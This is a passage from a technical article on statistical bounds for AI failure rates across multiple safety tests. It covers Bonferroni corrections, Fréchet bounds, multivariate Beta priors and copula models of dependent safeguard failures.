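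The same paper builds its region from Hoeffding intervals, whose half-width is √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)) for m tests of n prompts each and a total error chance of δ. With ten tests of 500 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 7.7 percentage points. Exact two-sided intervals with the same Bonferroni correction have an upper end of 1.19% when a test has no failures, so the correction causes little of the Hoeffding intervals' looseness.

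Bonferroni's argument also applies to quantities that combine two rates. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives a hypothetical example in which harm followed 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate with the safeguard is 0.04 times the rate without it. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound with the safeguard (about 6.8%) by the lower bound without it (about 16.6%), which gives 0.41. These bounds come from exact two-sided 95% intervals, so each has at most a 2.5% chance of error, and 0.41 is an upper bound on the true ratio with at least 95% confidence. The safeguard still appears to help, but possibly by much less than the observed rates suggest.

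### Claims that require every test to be clean

A developer who will report a bound for each test, regardless of the other tests' results, needs the Bonferroni correction. The correction is unnecessary for a claim that the developer will make only if all ten tests are clean.

Suppose the developer decides in advance to claim "all ten rates are at most 0.60%" if all ten tests are clean, and to claim nothing otherwise. If the claim is false, at least one test has a rate above 0.60%, and the probability that this test comes out clean is below 5%. The developer makes the false claim only if that test and the other nine are all clean, so the probability of making it is also below 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

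Medical statisticians use the same reasoning. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (Westphal and Zapf, 2021) covers studies that must show that a diagnostic test both detects enough sick patients and clears enough healthy ones. Because such a study succeeds only if it shows both, European regulators don't require a correction for having two targets.

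A developer can write down a plan beforehand to make the joint claim that every rate is at most 0.60% if all ten tests are clean, and otherwise to report the Bonferroni bounds, which are 1.05% for each clean test. The total chance of error stays within 5%. When every true rate is at most 1.05%, no Bonferroni bound can be too low, so only the joint claim can be wrong. When some rate is above 1.05%, the developer makes the joint claim only if that test is clean, and then its Bonferroni bound would also have been too low. The 5% chance of error allowed for the Bonferroni bounds already includes that case.

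A developer who tests ten candidate models and releases whichever had a clean run has ten chances of publishing a false bound, just as with repeated retesting, and so needs the 1.05% bound. Westphal and Zapf study this kind of selection in diagnostic research, where researchers evaluate several tests and recommend the best performer.

### The chance of any failure

The operator of an AI agent may care less about the rate of each kind of failure than about the chance that a run goes wrong in any way. Suppose a developer checks each of 500 independent agent runs for ten kinds of misconduct, such as deleting files or revealing passwords. If the developer counts a run as a failure whenever it fails at least one check, only one failure rate has to be estimated. If no run fails, the usual upper bound on this rate is 0.60%. The bound requires no assumption about how the checks are related, because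 the developer has observed whether each run failed any of them.

No check's failure rate can exceed the any-failure rate, so the 0.60% upper bound also applies to all ten checks. When there are failures, the any-failure bound is less informative about individual checks. If one check failed on 20 of the runs and the other nine never failed, the upper bound on the any-failure rate would be about 5.8%, while the Bonferroni bound for each of the other nine would still be 1.05%.

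Separate prompts for each test lead to the same figure by another route. Let q be the chance of at least one failure in one independent draw from each test:

q = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − p10)

The probability that all ten tests are clean is

(1 − p1)^500 (1 − p2)^500 ... (1 − p10)^500 = (1 − q)^500

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.60%. The tests are independent because each uses its own prompts in fresh sessions.

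A developer who adds the ten Bonferroni bounds gets 10.5% instead. Srivastava recommends such a sum as the safe choice when nobody knows how much different paths to harm overlap. The sum is valid here too, but it allows all ten rates to be at their limits at once. If all ten rates were 1.05%, the chance of ten clean tests would be 0.005^10, or about one in 10^23.

The clean record limits the sum of the rates much more tightly. The ten rates add up to at most −ln(1 − q), which is also 0.60% here, because p is never larger than −ln(1 − p). This is useful if the developer ran each check on a separate set of runs and wants to know how often a single run would fail at least one check. By Boole's inequality, that rate is no higher than the sum, so it is also at most 0.60%, however much the failures overlap. One failure in the ten tests would raise the bound on the sum to 0.95%.

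These results depend on equal test sizes. If one of the ten tests had only 50 prompts, the bound on q with no failures in any test would be 5.8%, because that test could account for all the risk.

### A Dirichlet prior over pass/fail patterns

A Bayesian analysis of tests scored on the same runs needs a joint prior for the rates. Westphal (2020), in *Simultaneous Inference for Multiple Proportions*, builds one from the patterns of passes and failures that a run can produce. With m tests there are 2^m patterns, and each run produces exactly one. The prior for the pattern probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It gives each pattern a positive weight that acts as a pseudo-count.

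The failure rate of a test is the sum of the probabilities of the patterns in which it fails. Under a Dirichlet prior on the pattern probabilities with total weight ν, the rate of test j has a Beta(α_j, ν − α_j) distribution, where α_j is the weight of the patterns in which test j fails. The joint distribution of the rates is the multivariate Beta model.

The analyst updates the prior by adding the number of runs with each pattern to that pattern's weight. The table shows an example with two tests and 500 runs.

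| Test A | Test B | Prior weight | Runs | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.5 | 493 | 493.5 |
| Fail | Pass | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fail | Fail | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 2 | 500 | 502 |

Test A's failure weight is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, so its failure rate has a Beta(6, 496) posterior with a mean of 1.2%. Test B's failure rate has a Beta(4, 498) posterior with a mean of 0.8%. Separate uniform priors on the two rates would give the same posteriors. The joint model also gives a posterior for the rate of failing at least one test, which is Beta(8.5, 493.5) with a mean of 1.7%.

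The mean of each rate is α_j/ν. Writing α_jk for the weight of the patterns in which tests j and k both fail, the covariance of their rates is

(ν α_jk − α_j α_k) / (ν²(ν + 1))

Replacing α_jk by α_j, and α_k by α_j, gives the variance of one rate. In the example, the correlation between the two rates is therefore

(502 × 1.5 − 6 × 4) / √(6 × 496 × 4 × 498) = 0.30

The tests' failure rates are positively correlated in the posterior, so if test A's true rate is higher than its estimate, test B's probably is too. To get a 95% joint credible region, the analyst draws many sets of rates from the posterior and gives each test an interval that cuts off the same tail probability. The analyst then adjusts that probability until, in 95% of the draws, every test's rate lies inside its interval.

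Low failure rates restrict the possible correlations. If the mean failure rates are 0.1% and 1%, the model allows a correlation between about −0.003 and 0.31. The upper limit is below 1 because, even if every failure of the rarer kind came with a failure of the more common kind, nine tenths of the more common failures would still occur alone. The model therefore has no prior with a correlation of 0.5 between two such rates.

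The number of weights also grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten tests to more than a million for 20. Westphal considers the full model practical only up to about ten tests. For more tests, he keeps only the total weight and the weights for single tests and pairs of tests, and approximates the joint distribution with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one.

### Two misleading priors after a clean record

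Giving every pattern a weight of one may seem neutral, but it creates a strong prior on each test's failure rate when there are many tests. For a single test, it gives the ordinary uniform prior, but with ten tests, each test fails in 512 of the 1,024 patterns, so its failure rate has a Beta(512, 512) prior, concentrated tightly around 50%. After 500 runs that pass all ten tests, the posterior is Beta(512, 1012). Its mean is 34%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 36%, even though no run has failed any test. Bringing the mean down to 1% would take 50,176 clean runs.

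The vague prior in Westphal's simulations avoids this by spreading a total weight of 2 evenly over all the patterns. Each rate then has a uniform prior, and the rates start out uncorrelated. After 500 clean runs, however, the posterior correlation between any two rates is

(502 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) / (1 × 501) = 0.499

No run failed either test, so the data contain no information about whether the failures would coincide. The posterior correlation comes from the prior, because all 500 runs add weight to the pattern with only passes and leave the weights of the failing patterns unchanged. Each rate has a prior failure weight of 1, half of it from patterns in which both tests fail. The correlation would be near 0 if almost none of that weight came from shared failures, and near 1 if almost all of it did. In both cases, each rate would still have the same uniform prior and the same 0.60% upper bound.

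When passes and failures are both common, the data can override such a prior. Westphal gives an example with three success rates, a prior weight of 20 and a prior correlation of 0.5 for each pair. After 317 observations, with success rates between 71% and 84%, the three posterior correlations were 0.13, 0.36 and 0.51.

The choice of joint prior has a large effect on the upper bound for the any-failure rate. After 500 runs that are clean on all ten tests, the bound is 0.94% if the analyst spreads a weight of 2 over the patterns and 3.1% if they combine ten independent posteriors from uniform priors. The lower figure is not evidence that failures coincide, since both analyses use the same clean runs.

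Under both priors, an analyst who has seen no data would also expect 99.9% of runs to fail at least one test. Westphal points out that under independent uniform priors, the probability that at least one failure rate exceeds a fixed limit approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. With ten tests, the prior probability that every failure rate is below 1% is 10^−20. He suggests a prior with more total weight as one way to control this, provided that its mean is below the limit. When the tests are scored on the same runs, it is simpler to put a uniform prior directly on the any-failure rate, which gives the familiar 0.60%.

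### Why normal approximations fail at zero or one

Many joint methods approximate the observed rates by a multivariate normal distribution. One common region contains every vector of rates θ that satisfies

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ c

Here θ̂ is the vector of observed rates, Σ̂ is their estimated covariance matrix, and c is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With two tests, the region is an ellipse, which is tilted if the estimates are correlated.

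A test without failures has an estimated variance of zero. Its estimated covariance with every other test is also zero, because its outcome never changes. Its row and column in Σ̂ therefore contain only zeros, so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse) and the formula is undefined. A test that fails every time causes the same problem. Westphal notes that an observed rate of zero or one becomes more likely as the number of tests increases.

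The related maxT method produces a box instead of an ellipse. It uses the estimated correlations to find a multiplier for the standard errors, and this multiplier is smaller than Bonferroni's when the tests are positively correlated. But a test with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, so the box has no width in that test's dimension, and the test's estimated correlations with the others are undefined (0/0).

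Software can hide the problem without solving it. Westphal and Zapf's package moves the estimated rates slightly towards one half by default, to prevent singular matrices. Suppose an analyst does this by adding one failure and one pass to each of ten clean tests of 500. Each estimated failure rate becomes 0.20%, with a standard error of about the same size. A normal approximation with Bonferroni's correction then gives an upper bound of 0.71%, compared with 1.05% for the exact method. A model with a true failure rate just above 0.71% on one of the tests would still have no failures on it 2.8% of the time, more than five times the intended 0.5%.

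In Westphal and Zapf's simulations, both maxT and Bonferroni's method could produce too many false positives in small samples. Bonferroni's method had this problem because they applied it to Wald statistics. Combined with exact bounds, it keeps its guarantee at any sample size. Their bootstrap methods controlled the error rate better, but resampling a test with no failures produces only samples with no failures, so an analyst would again depend on an adjustment to the data.

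### Bounds without an independence assumption

Developers often calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the success rates of its parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on pairs of AI agents that worked on retail and financial tasks. In each pair, one agent handed its work to the other, and fixed code checked whether each had followed its rules.

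When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, and at least one failed on 40.3%. If the failures had been independent, those rates would have been 14.6% and 61.9%. Bad work from the first agent could have caused some of the second agent's failures, but the association also appeared in setups where the agents never saw each other's output.

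Assuming independence therefore overestimated the chance that at least one agent would fail and underestimated the chance that both would. The second error is more dangerous for a developer who uses one agent to check another. Replacing the second agent's model with one from a different company reduced the overlap, but both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one failed.

The Fréchet bounds require no assumption about dependence. For two safeguards with failure rates a and b, the chance that both fail is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and b. In Srivastava's example, the rates are 10% and 20%, so the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 2% if the failures were independent.

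The effect of assuming independence depends on the question, especially when failures are rare. Ten tests that each have a 1% failure rate have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure if they are independent, and at most a 10% chance under any form of dependence. But two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time fail together in 0.01% of cases if they are independent, and in up to 1% of cases if they are not. Low failure rates on separate tests of two safeguards are therefore poor evidence that at least one of them will work.

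The Fréchet bounds can be useless for systems whose parts fail often. For example, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the bounds by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. They calculate an exact interval for each single and group success rate, with a Bonferroni correction, then find the lowest probability that every agent succeeds among all joint distributions consistent with those intervals. This is a linear program because the probability being minimized and the constrained success rates are all sums of the probabilities of individual patterns of success and failure.

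The paper applies the method to four agents on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. From the results for single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised this bound to 41.2%. An exact one-sided bound calculated directly from the number of tasks on which all four succeeded would be higher, at about 50%, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the joint outcome from the results for smaller groups.

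The gap is wider for clean safety tests. Applied to 500 runs that pass ten checks, the same approach gives these upper bounds on the any-failure rate:

| Information used | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Failures on each single check | 11.9% |
| Failures on single checks and pairs | 7.6% |
| Runs that failed any check | 0.60% |

A developer who can score every run on every check should therefore do so and keep the results for each run. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software uses the direct bound only if the user states that the whole system ran on the same tasks, and otherwise defaults to the linear program. If that statement is false, the guarantee can be invalid, and the software can't detect the error from the table of results. Forgetting to make the statement when it is true only loosens the bound.

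Fitting a model of the dependence carries a different risk. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two joint distributions for three components with the same single and pair success rates. All three components succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first distribution and 33.0% in the second. The researchers fitted a Gaussian copula, a common model of dependence that matches the first distribution, to data simulated from the second. The copula's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's bound was correct in every simulation. These components failed far more often than current models do on most safety tests, but the problem doesn't depend on the failure rate, because data on pairs don't determine how often three events occur together.

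### Intervals for a composite score

Some evaluators combine several measures into one score, and dependence between the measures affects the width of the score's confidence interval. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies scores built from measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness. All three come from the same test sample, so an unusual sample can push several of them up or down together. The paper estimates the covariance between the measures by resampling the test cases and recalculating every measure on each new sample.

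In one example, Sokolov and colleagues simulate an agent with two safeguards. A gate decides whether to authorise an action, and a verifier later checks whether the action matched the authorisation. Statistical models of the two stages scored 0.937 and 0.862 on 300 test cases. Multiplying these gives a composite score of 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11.0% narrower. If the required score were 0.77, the system would pass under the assumption of independence, but the wider interval includes 0.77 and would leave the decision open.

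When two components contribute equally to the uncertainty and their estimates have correlation ρ, the interval that accounts for this correlation is √(1 + ρ) times as wide as the one that assumes independence. In another of their examples, the estimates for two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 cases had a correlation of 0.71. Assuming independence made the interval 23.6% too narrow, as the formula predicts.

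A negative correlation has the opposite effect. On the same credit data, assuming independence widened the intervals by up to about 3% for most versions of a score that combined the three measures for a single model. Sokolov and colleagues also ran simulations with known true scores. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the dependence contained the true score 80.2% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the correlations, compared with 94.1% to 97.1% for intervals that allowed for it.

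These scores were all well away from the ends of their range. Both the joint region and the width formula require an invertible covariance matrix, so neither works when a component never varies. Suppose a developer averages the failure rates of ten separate tests of 500 prompts each, and the only failures are five in one test. The average is 0.10%. Resampling gives the nine tests without failures no uncertainty, and a normal interval for the average extends to 0.19%. An exact interval based on five failures in 5,000 prompts extends to 0.23%.

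## Copula models when rates are near zero or one

Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of cases (the Fréchet bounds). A copula lets a developer keep each safeguard's 1% failure rate and add an assumption about how often the failures coincide. Analysts usually fit that assumption to data. When hardly any runs fail, the data contain almost no information about coincident failures, so the estimated rate of joint failure depends mainly on the copula and its prior.

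### Sklar's theorem and the Gaussian copula

Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution splits into the distributions of the separate variables and a copula C. For m variables with distribution functions F1 to Fm,

F(x1, ..., xm) = C(F1(x1), ..., Fm(xm))

C is the joint distribution function of m variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem also works in reverse, so combining any copula with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

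The most common choice is the Gaussian copula:

C(u1, ..., um) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u1), ..., Φ⁻¹(um))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns each uniform variable into a standard normal one, and Φ_R is the joint distribution function of m standard normal variables with correlation matrix R. The entries of R are called latent correlations because nobody observes the normal variables.

### Joining outcomes and joining uncertain rates

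A Gaussian copula can join the pass/fail outcomes of a single run on several tests. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, describe how to simulate such outcomes:

1. Draw m normal variables Z1 to Zm with correlation matrix R.
2. Record a failure on test j if Zj is below the threshold Φ⁻¹(pj), where pj is that test's failure rate.
3. Repeat for the next run.

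For a failure rate of 1%, the threshold is −2.33. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of language models this way. If every pair has the same latent correlation r, each normal variable can be written as

Zj = √r U + √(1 − r) ξj

where all the models share U and each has its own independent ξj. A very low U then represents a question that most of the models find hard.

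A copula can also join the posterior distributions of several failure rates:

1. Draw Z1 to Zm as before.
2. Convert each one to a uniform variable, Uj = Φ(Zj).
3. Set pj to the value below which a share Uj of test j's Beta posterior lies.

Each draw is now a set of possible failure rates rather than a set of outcomes. With a uniform prior and no failures in 500 trials, the third step is pj = 1 − (1 − Uj)^(1/501).

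A latent correlation between outcomes describes whether failures tend to occur in the same run. A latent correlation between rates describes whether learning that one rate is higher than expected should also raise the estimate of the other. Two tests with separate prompts have no runs in common, but their rates could still be related because the same safety training affects both. If two safeguards were tested on the same million runs, the tester would know both rates almost exactly, but the correlation between outcomes would still determine how often both fail.

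Draws of the rates give a joint credible box in the same way as for the multivariate Beta model. With a Gaussian copula, the analyst can find the common tail probability from the normal variables. For a set of upper bounds, they find the value c that all the Zj stay below in 95% of draws, then take the Φ(c) quantile of each Beta posterior. These are the results for ten tests with 500 passes each and uniform priors:

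| Latent correlation between the rates | Upper bound for each test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.98% |
| 0.9 | 0.79% |
| 1 | 0.60% |

Bonferroni's method gives 1.05% under any dependence, so a developer gains little from the copula unless the latent correlation is close to 1. A developer can't establish that from ten tests without failures.

### One latent correlation at different failure rates

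A latent correlation of 0.5 between outcomes has very different effects on tests with different failure rates. Write tA and tB for the two thresholds and Φ2 for the joint distribution function of two normal variables with correlation r, so that Φ2(tA, tB; r) is the chance that both tests fail. Wong and Ben Chaouch give the correlation between the two failure indicators, which are 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

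[Φ2(tA, tB; r) − pA pB] / √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

The table applies this to two tests with equal failure rates and a latent correlation of 0.5.

| Failure rate of each test | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Correlation of failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 0.33 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.25 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.12 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0001% | 0.05 | 60 |

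For rare failures, the correlation between two tests' pass/fail results is close to the chance that test B fails when test A has failed. At a failure rate of 1%, A's latent normal variable averages about −2.7 when A fails. With a latent correlation of 0.5, B's variable then averages about −1.3, and B fails only if it falls below the threshold of about −2.3, which happens 13% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the threshold is lower, and B fails in only about 5% of the runs where A does.

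The odds ratio moves in the opposite direction, showing stronger dependence under the same copula as failures become rarer. It is the product of the probabilities of the two matching results (both pass, both fail) divided by the product of the probabilities of the two mixed ones. When each test fails 1% of the time, the correlation is only 0.12, yet joint failures are 13 times as common as independence would predict. A report that only calls the two tests "weakly correlated" therefore omits how much more often they fail together than independent tests would.

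Unequal rates restrict the correlation further, as in the multivariate Beta model. If test A fails 1% of the time and test B 10%, both can fail in at most 1% of runs, so the highest possible correlation is

(0.01 − 0.01 × 0.10) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30

The lowest possible correlation between the failures is −0.03, when they never coincide. It is close to zero because independent tests would both fail in only 0.1% of runs, so the joint failure rate can be at most 0.1 percentage points lower than under independence. A correlation of 0.30 between these failures is the strongest positive dependence possible, although the latent correlation can still take any value from −1 to 1.

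Confusing outcome correlations with latent correlations can cause large errors. Published intraclass correlations describe outcomes, so an analyst has to convert them to latent correlations before using them in a Gaussian copula. An outcome correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.16 if both failure rates are 50%, and 0.46 if both are 1%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports this mistake in an earlier version of its analysis of 67 language models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53, while the average latent correlation was 0.78. A Gaussian copula with a single shared factor predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 0.16% of problems using the error correlation, and on 2.1% using the latent correlation.

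With three or more tests, there may be no Gaussian copula that matches every pair's outcome correlation, even if each one is converted correctly. Each pair's outcome correlation corresponds to only one latent correlation, because the outcome correlation always rises with the latent one. Wong and Ben Chaouch point out that these latent correlations may not form a valid correlation matrix. This happened with Chen's 67 models, and replacing the matrix with the nearest valid one lowered the average latent correlation from 0.78 to 0.74.

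### Fitting a copula to few or no failures

If 500 runs all pass both tests, the observed correlation is 0/0, and so is the odds ratio. A likelihood calculation does produce an answer, but not a useful one. For fixed failure rates, the probability of the clean record is

[1 − pA − pB + Φ2(tA, tB; r)]^500

The probability of observing no failures on either test rises with the latent correlation, because overlapping failures leave more runs without any failure. If both failure rates are 1%, the probability over 500 runs is 0.004% for independent tests, 0.008% for a latent correlation of 0.5 and 0.66% for a correlation of 1. A program that searches for the best-fitting correlation at these rates will therefore go to the upper limit, even though the data contain no coinciding failures.

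If both rates are 0.1%, the clean record has a probability of 37% under independence and 61% under perfect dependence. The ratio is only 1.6, so the posterior for r in a Bayesian analysis would be close to the prior. If the program also fits the failure rates, it sets them to zero, where every value of r fits equally well. The apparent evidence about dependence comes entirely from the failure rates that the analyst assumes.

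When there are only a few failures, a single run can greatly change the estimated latent correlation. Suppose two tests each fail five times in the same 500 runs. The best-fitting latent correlation is −1 if no run fails both tests and about 0.62 if one run does. Independent tests with five failures each would have no shared failures about 95% of the time, and tests with a latent correlation of 0.5 would have none about half the time, so the estimate of −1 is poor evidence that the failures are negatively correlated. A developer who used it would wrongly conclude that two safeguards can never fail together.

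### Why the copula of pass/fail data is not unique

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only when every variable is continuous. For other data, it determines the copula C only at values that each variable's distribution function takes. For two pass/fail tests with failure rates pA and pB, the only such point that matters is (pA, pB), where C gives the probability that both tests fail. Any copula with the right value at that point gives the same probabilities for the four patterns of passes and failures.

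Genest and Nešlehová set out the consequences of this in 2007. In *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019), Geenens extends one of their examples to two independent pass/fail variables. The copula of independence, C(u, v) = uv, fits them, but so do many copulas that would represent dependence between continuous variables. He therefore considers any measure of dependence calculated from the fitted copula uninterpretable. *Multivariate Count Time Series Modelling* (2021) raises the same problem for counts with many ties, such as several zeros.

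Geenens also reports Faugeras's 2017 argument that a copula can't be separated from the failure rates. Genest and Nešlehová had successfully fitted a Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula to pass/fail data, but Faugeras showed that this family is compatible with only some pairs of rates. Its formula is C(u, v) = uv[1 + θ(1 − u)(1 − v)], with θ between −1 and 1. If both tests fail 1% of the time, the largest θ raises the joint failure rate only from 0.01% at θ = 0 to about 0.02%. If the true joint rate were 0.1%, no member of the family would fit.

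*A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016), however, cites several statisticians who think that non-uniqueness has no major practical consequences. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) gives conditions under which an analyst who has chosen a family of copulas can still determine its parameter from discrete data.

Each side seems right about a different use of copulas. For two tests at fixed failure rates, a latent correlation is another way of writing the joint failure rate, and any copula family that can produce that rate will do. Geenens would instead use the odds ratio, which together with the two failure rates also determines the probabilities of all four pass/fail outcomes. The choice of family matters once the analyst applies the fitted copula to cases outside the data, such as a lower failure rate or a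 third test.

### Tail dependence

Suppose a developer measures the dependence between two tests on an old model, which fails each test half the time and both in a third of runs. The new model fails each test only 1% of the time. To predict how often it fails both, the developer assumes that the copula has stayed the same.

A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5 matches the old data. So does a Student t copula with the same correlation. It divides all the normal variables in a run by one shared random number, so an occasional run has extreme values on every test. A third option is the Clayton copula,

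C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

With θ = 1, C(0.5, 0.5) is 1/(2 + 2 − 1), which is also one third. All three even have the same Kendall's tau, a rank correlation for continuous data, of 1/3. Their predictions for rarer failures are nevertheless far apart:

| Failure rate of each test | Gaussian | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
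| 1% | 0.13% | 0.29% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.026% | 0.050% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the Clayton copula gives 1/(100 + 100 − 1), or 0.50%, which is almost four times the Gaussian figure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the Clayton figure is about nine times the Gaussian one.

The difference comes from tail dependence, which is the chance that one test fails given that the other has failed, in the limit as both failure rates approach zero. This limit is zero for a Gaussian copula with any latent correlation below 1, 0.25 for this Student t copula, and 0.5 for this Clayton copula.

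The Clayton copula is also asymmetric, and here its strong dependence is at the failure end. Reversing it, so that the strong dependence is among the clearest passes, still gives a joint failure rate of one third when the individual failure rates are 50%, but only 0.02% when they are 1%. Four copula models that agree exactly on the old data therefore give joint failure rates from 0.02% to 0.50% when the individual rates fall to 1%.

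Telling the two copulas apart would take a lot of new data. In 500 runs with a failure rate of 1% on each test, the Gaussian copula predicts an average of 0.6 joint failures and the Clayton copula predicts 2.5. Observing no joint failures would favour the Gaussian copula, but this would still happen 8% of the time under the Clayton copula.

### When all the models fail together

Chen's results for 67 models from 21 providers provide a test of copulas on real AI outcomes. The models ranged from the leading systems of mid-2026 to small open ones. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (exact 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A Gaussian copula with a separate latent correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%. A Clayton copula, fitted to the average rate at which two models failed together, predicted 2.6%, so allowing for tail dependence hardly helped.

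Chen attributes the gap to a group of questions that every model gets wrong. Pairwise correlations don't determine the size of this group, for the same reason they didn't determine the joint success rate of three agents in the example from Bhardwaj and colleagues. Questions with wrong answer keys could have the same effect, since the automatic grading would mark every model wrong.

Seventeen shared failures is a small sample, and these models fail far more often than current models do on most safety tests. The mechanism still matters for safeguards. If one kind of attack makes up 0.3% of attempts and gets past every filter, at least 0.3% of attempts will succeed, however weakly the filters' failures are correlated on other attacks. A developer who fits a copula to pairs of filters could miss this.

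### How well copula intervals cover the truth

Westphal compared three ways to calculate a joint credible box. The first draws from the full multivariate Beta posterior, the second joins the separate Beta posteriors with a Gaussian copula, and the third approximates the posterior with a multivariate normal distribution. He simulated 5 or 10 classifiers, all tested on the same 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 cases. He drew their true accuracies from multivariate Beta distributions with means of 70% or 75%.

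The full model and the copula both had coverage close to the intended 95%. The normal approximation did clearly worse when the analysis used a vague prior, particularly with small samples. Some of its regions also extended below 0% or above 100%. With ten classifiers and 50 cases, apparently only 42% of its regions stayed within these limits under the vague prior, compared with at least 94% with 200 or more cases. Westphal concludes that the copula is a reasonable default when the full model is too large to compute.

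The simulation did not test rates near zero or one. Even the most spread-out distribution of true accuracies, which had a mean of 75% and the weight of 20 earlier cases, produces a failure rate below 1% only about once in a million draws. The coverage figures are also averages over these distributions, so they do not show the coverage at any fixed rate. The nearest thing to evidence about such extreme rates is Westphal's remark that the normal approximation got worse in scenarios where they were more likely.

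The copula approximation seems to work well for tests without failures. If two tests share 500 runs without a failure and the analyst uses Westphal's vague prior, the full posterior and its copula approximation both give a joint upper bound of about 0.7% on each test's failure rate. The approximation's weakness is that the correlation it uses, about 0.5, comes from the prior.

Clustering can reduce coverage more than the approximation does. Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes*, studied how often two blood measurements are both unusually high. In one simulation, each of 256 patients had two pairs of measurements, the two pairs were identical 40% of the time, and all values were rounded. The simulation estimated the probability that both measurements were above their 95th percentiles. With data from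 a Student t copula, uncorrected 95% posterior intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. Across six families of copulas, with and without clustering and rounding, the coverage of uncorrected intervals ranged from 80% to 94%.

Those intervals treated repeat measurements as independent and the separate distributions as known. Aich and colleagues tried two corrections, rescaling the posterior to match the variation between patients and resampling whole patients. Both brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.7%. Neither would help with a safety test with no failures, because it has no variation between clusters to measure.

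The simulations also always fitted the family that had generated the data. With real data, the right family is unknown. In measurements from 107,387 emergency patients, 430 patients (4.0 per 1,000) had both values above the cut-offs. The Gaussian copula gave a rate 18% too low and the Student t copula one 33% too high, although the Student t copula had the best overall fit of the eight families tried. The family with the worst overall fit was only 4% too high. A standard measure of fit covers the whole range of the data, most of which is far from the joint extremes. Aich and colleagues could detect these errors by comparing the estimates with the 430 observed cases, but a test with no joint failures has no such cases for comparison.

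### A copula fit to AI task results

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses a Gaussian copula to predict whether mixing two language models will solve more problems than resampling one. Each model's success rate varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, as in the Beta-binomial model, and the copula joins the two models' rates on the same problem. Iyengar estimates the copula's latent correlation from a pilot with several attempts per problem.

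The estimated correlations between pairs of models were 0.67 to 0.96 on mathematics and programming problems, so the models mostly struggled with the same problems. Assuming independence gave an average error of 2.8 percentage points in the predicted gain from mixing models, compared with 0.4 points for the copula. For one pair, the predicted gain was 5 points under independence and 2.4 under the copula, while the actual gain was 1.6.

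This is good evidence for a copula when the pilot contains plenty of successes and failures. The fit was worse near zero. Iyengar also used the records of 175 software agents on 500 programming tasks, 26 of which no agent had solved. A Beta distribution put too little probability on tasks that are never solved. When used to predict how many tasks at least one agent in a larger group would solve, it was off by 3.8 points on average. A more flexible distribution, which can assign positive probability to exactly zero, reduced the error to 2.2 points.

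These are success rates on useful work, and Iyengar did not study safety failures. The same weakness could matter more in a safety test, because many prompts may never produce a failure while a few produce one often. If one of two models never failed in the pilot, the pilot would also give no information about whether the two fail on the same prompts.

### Reporting a range of dependence

A developer who has to combine separate tests can report the result for several assumptions instead of one fitted value. If two safeguards each fail on 1% of attacks, the chance that both fail is:

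| Assumption | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Gaussian copula, latent correlation 0.5 | 0.13% |
| Gaussian copula, latent correlation 0.8 | 0.38% |
| Clayton copula, θ = 1 | 0.50% |
| No assumption | at most 1% |

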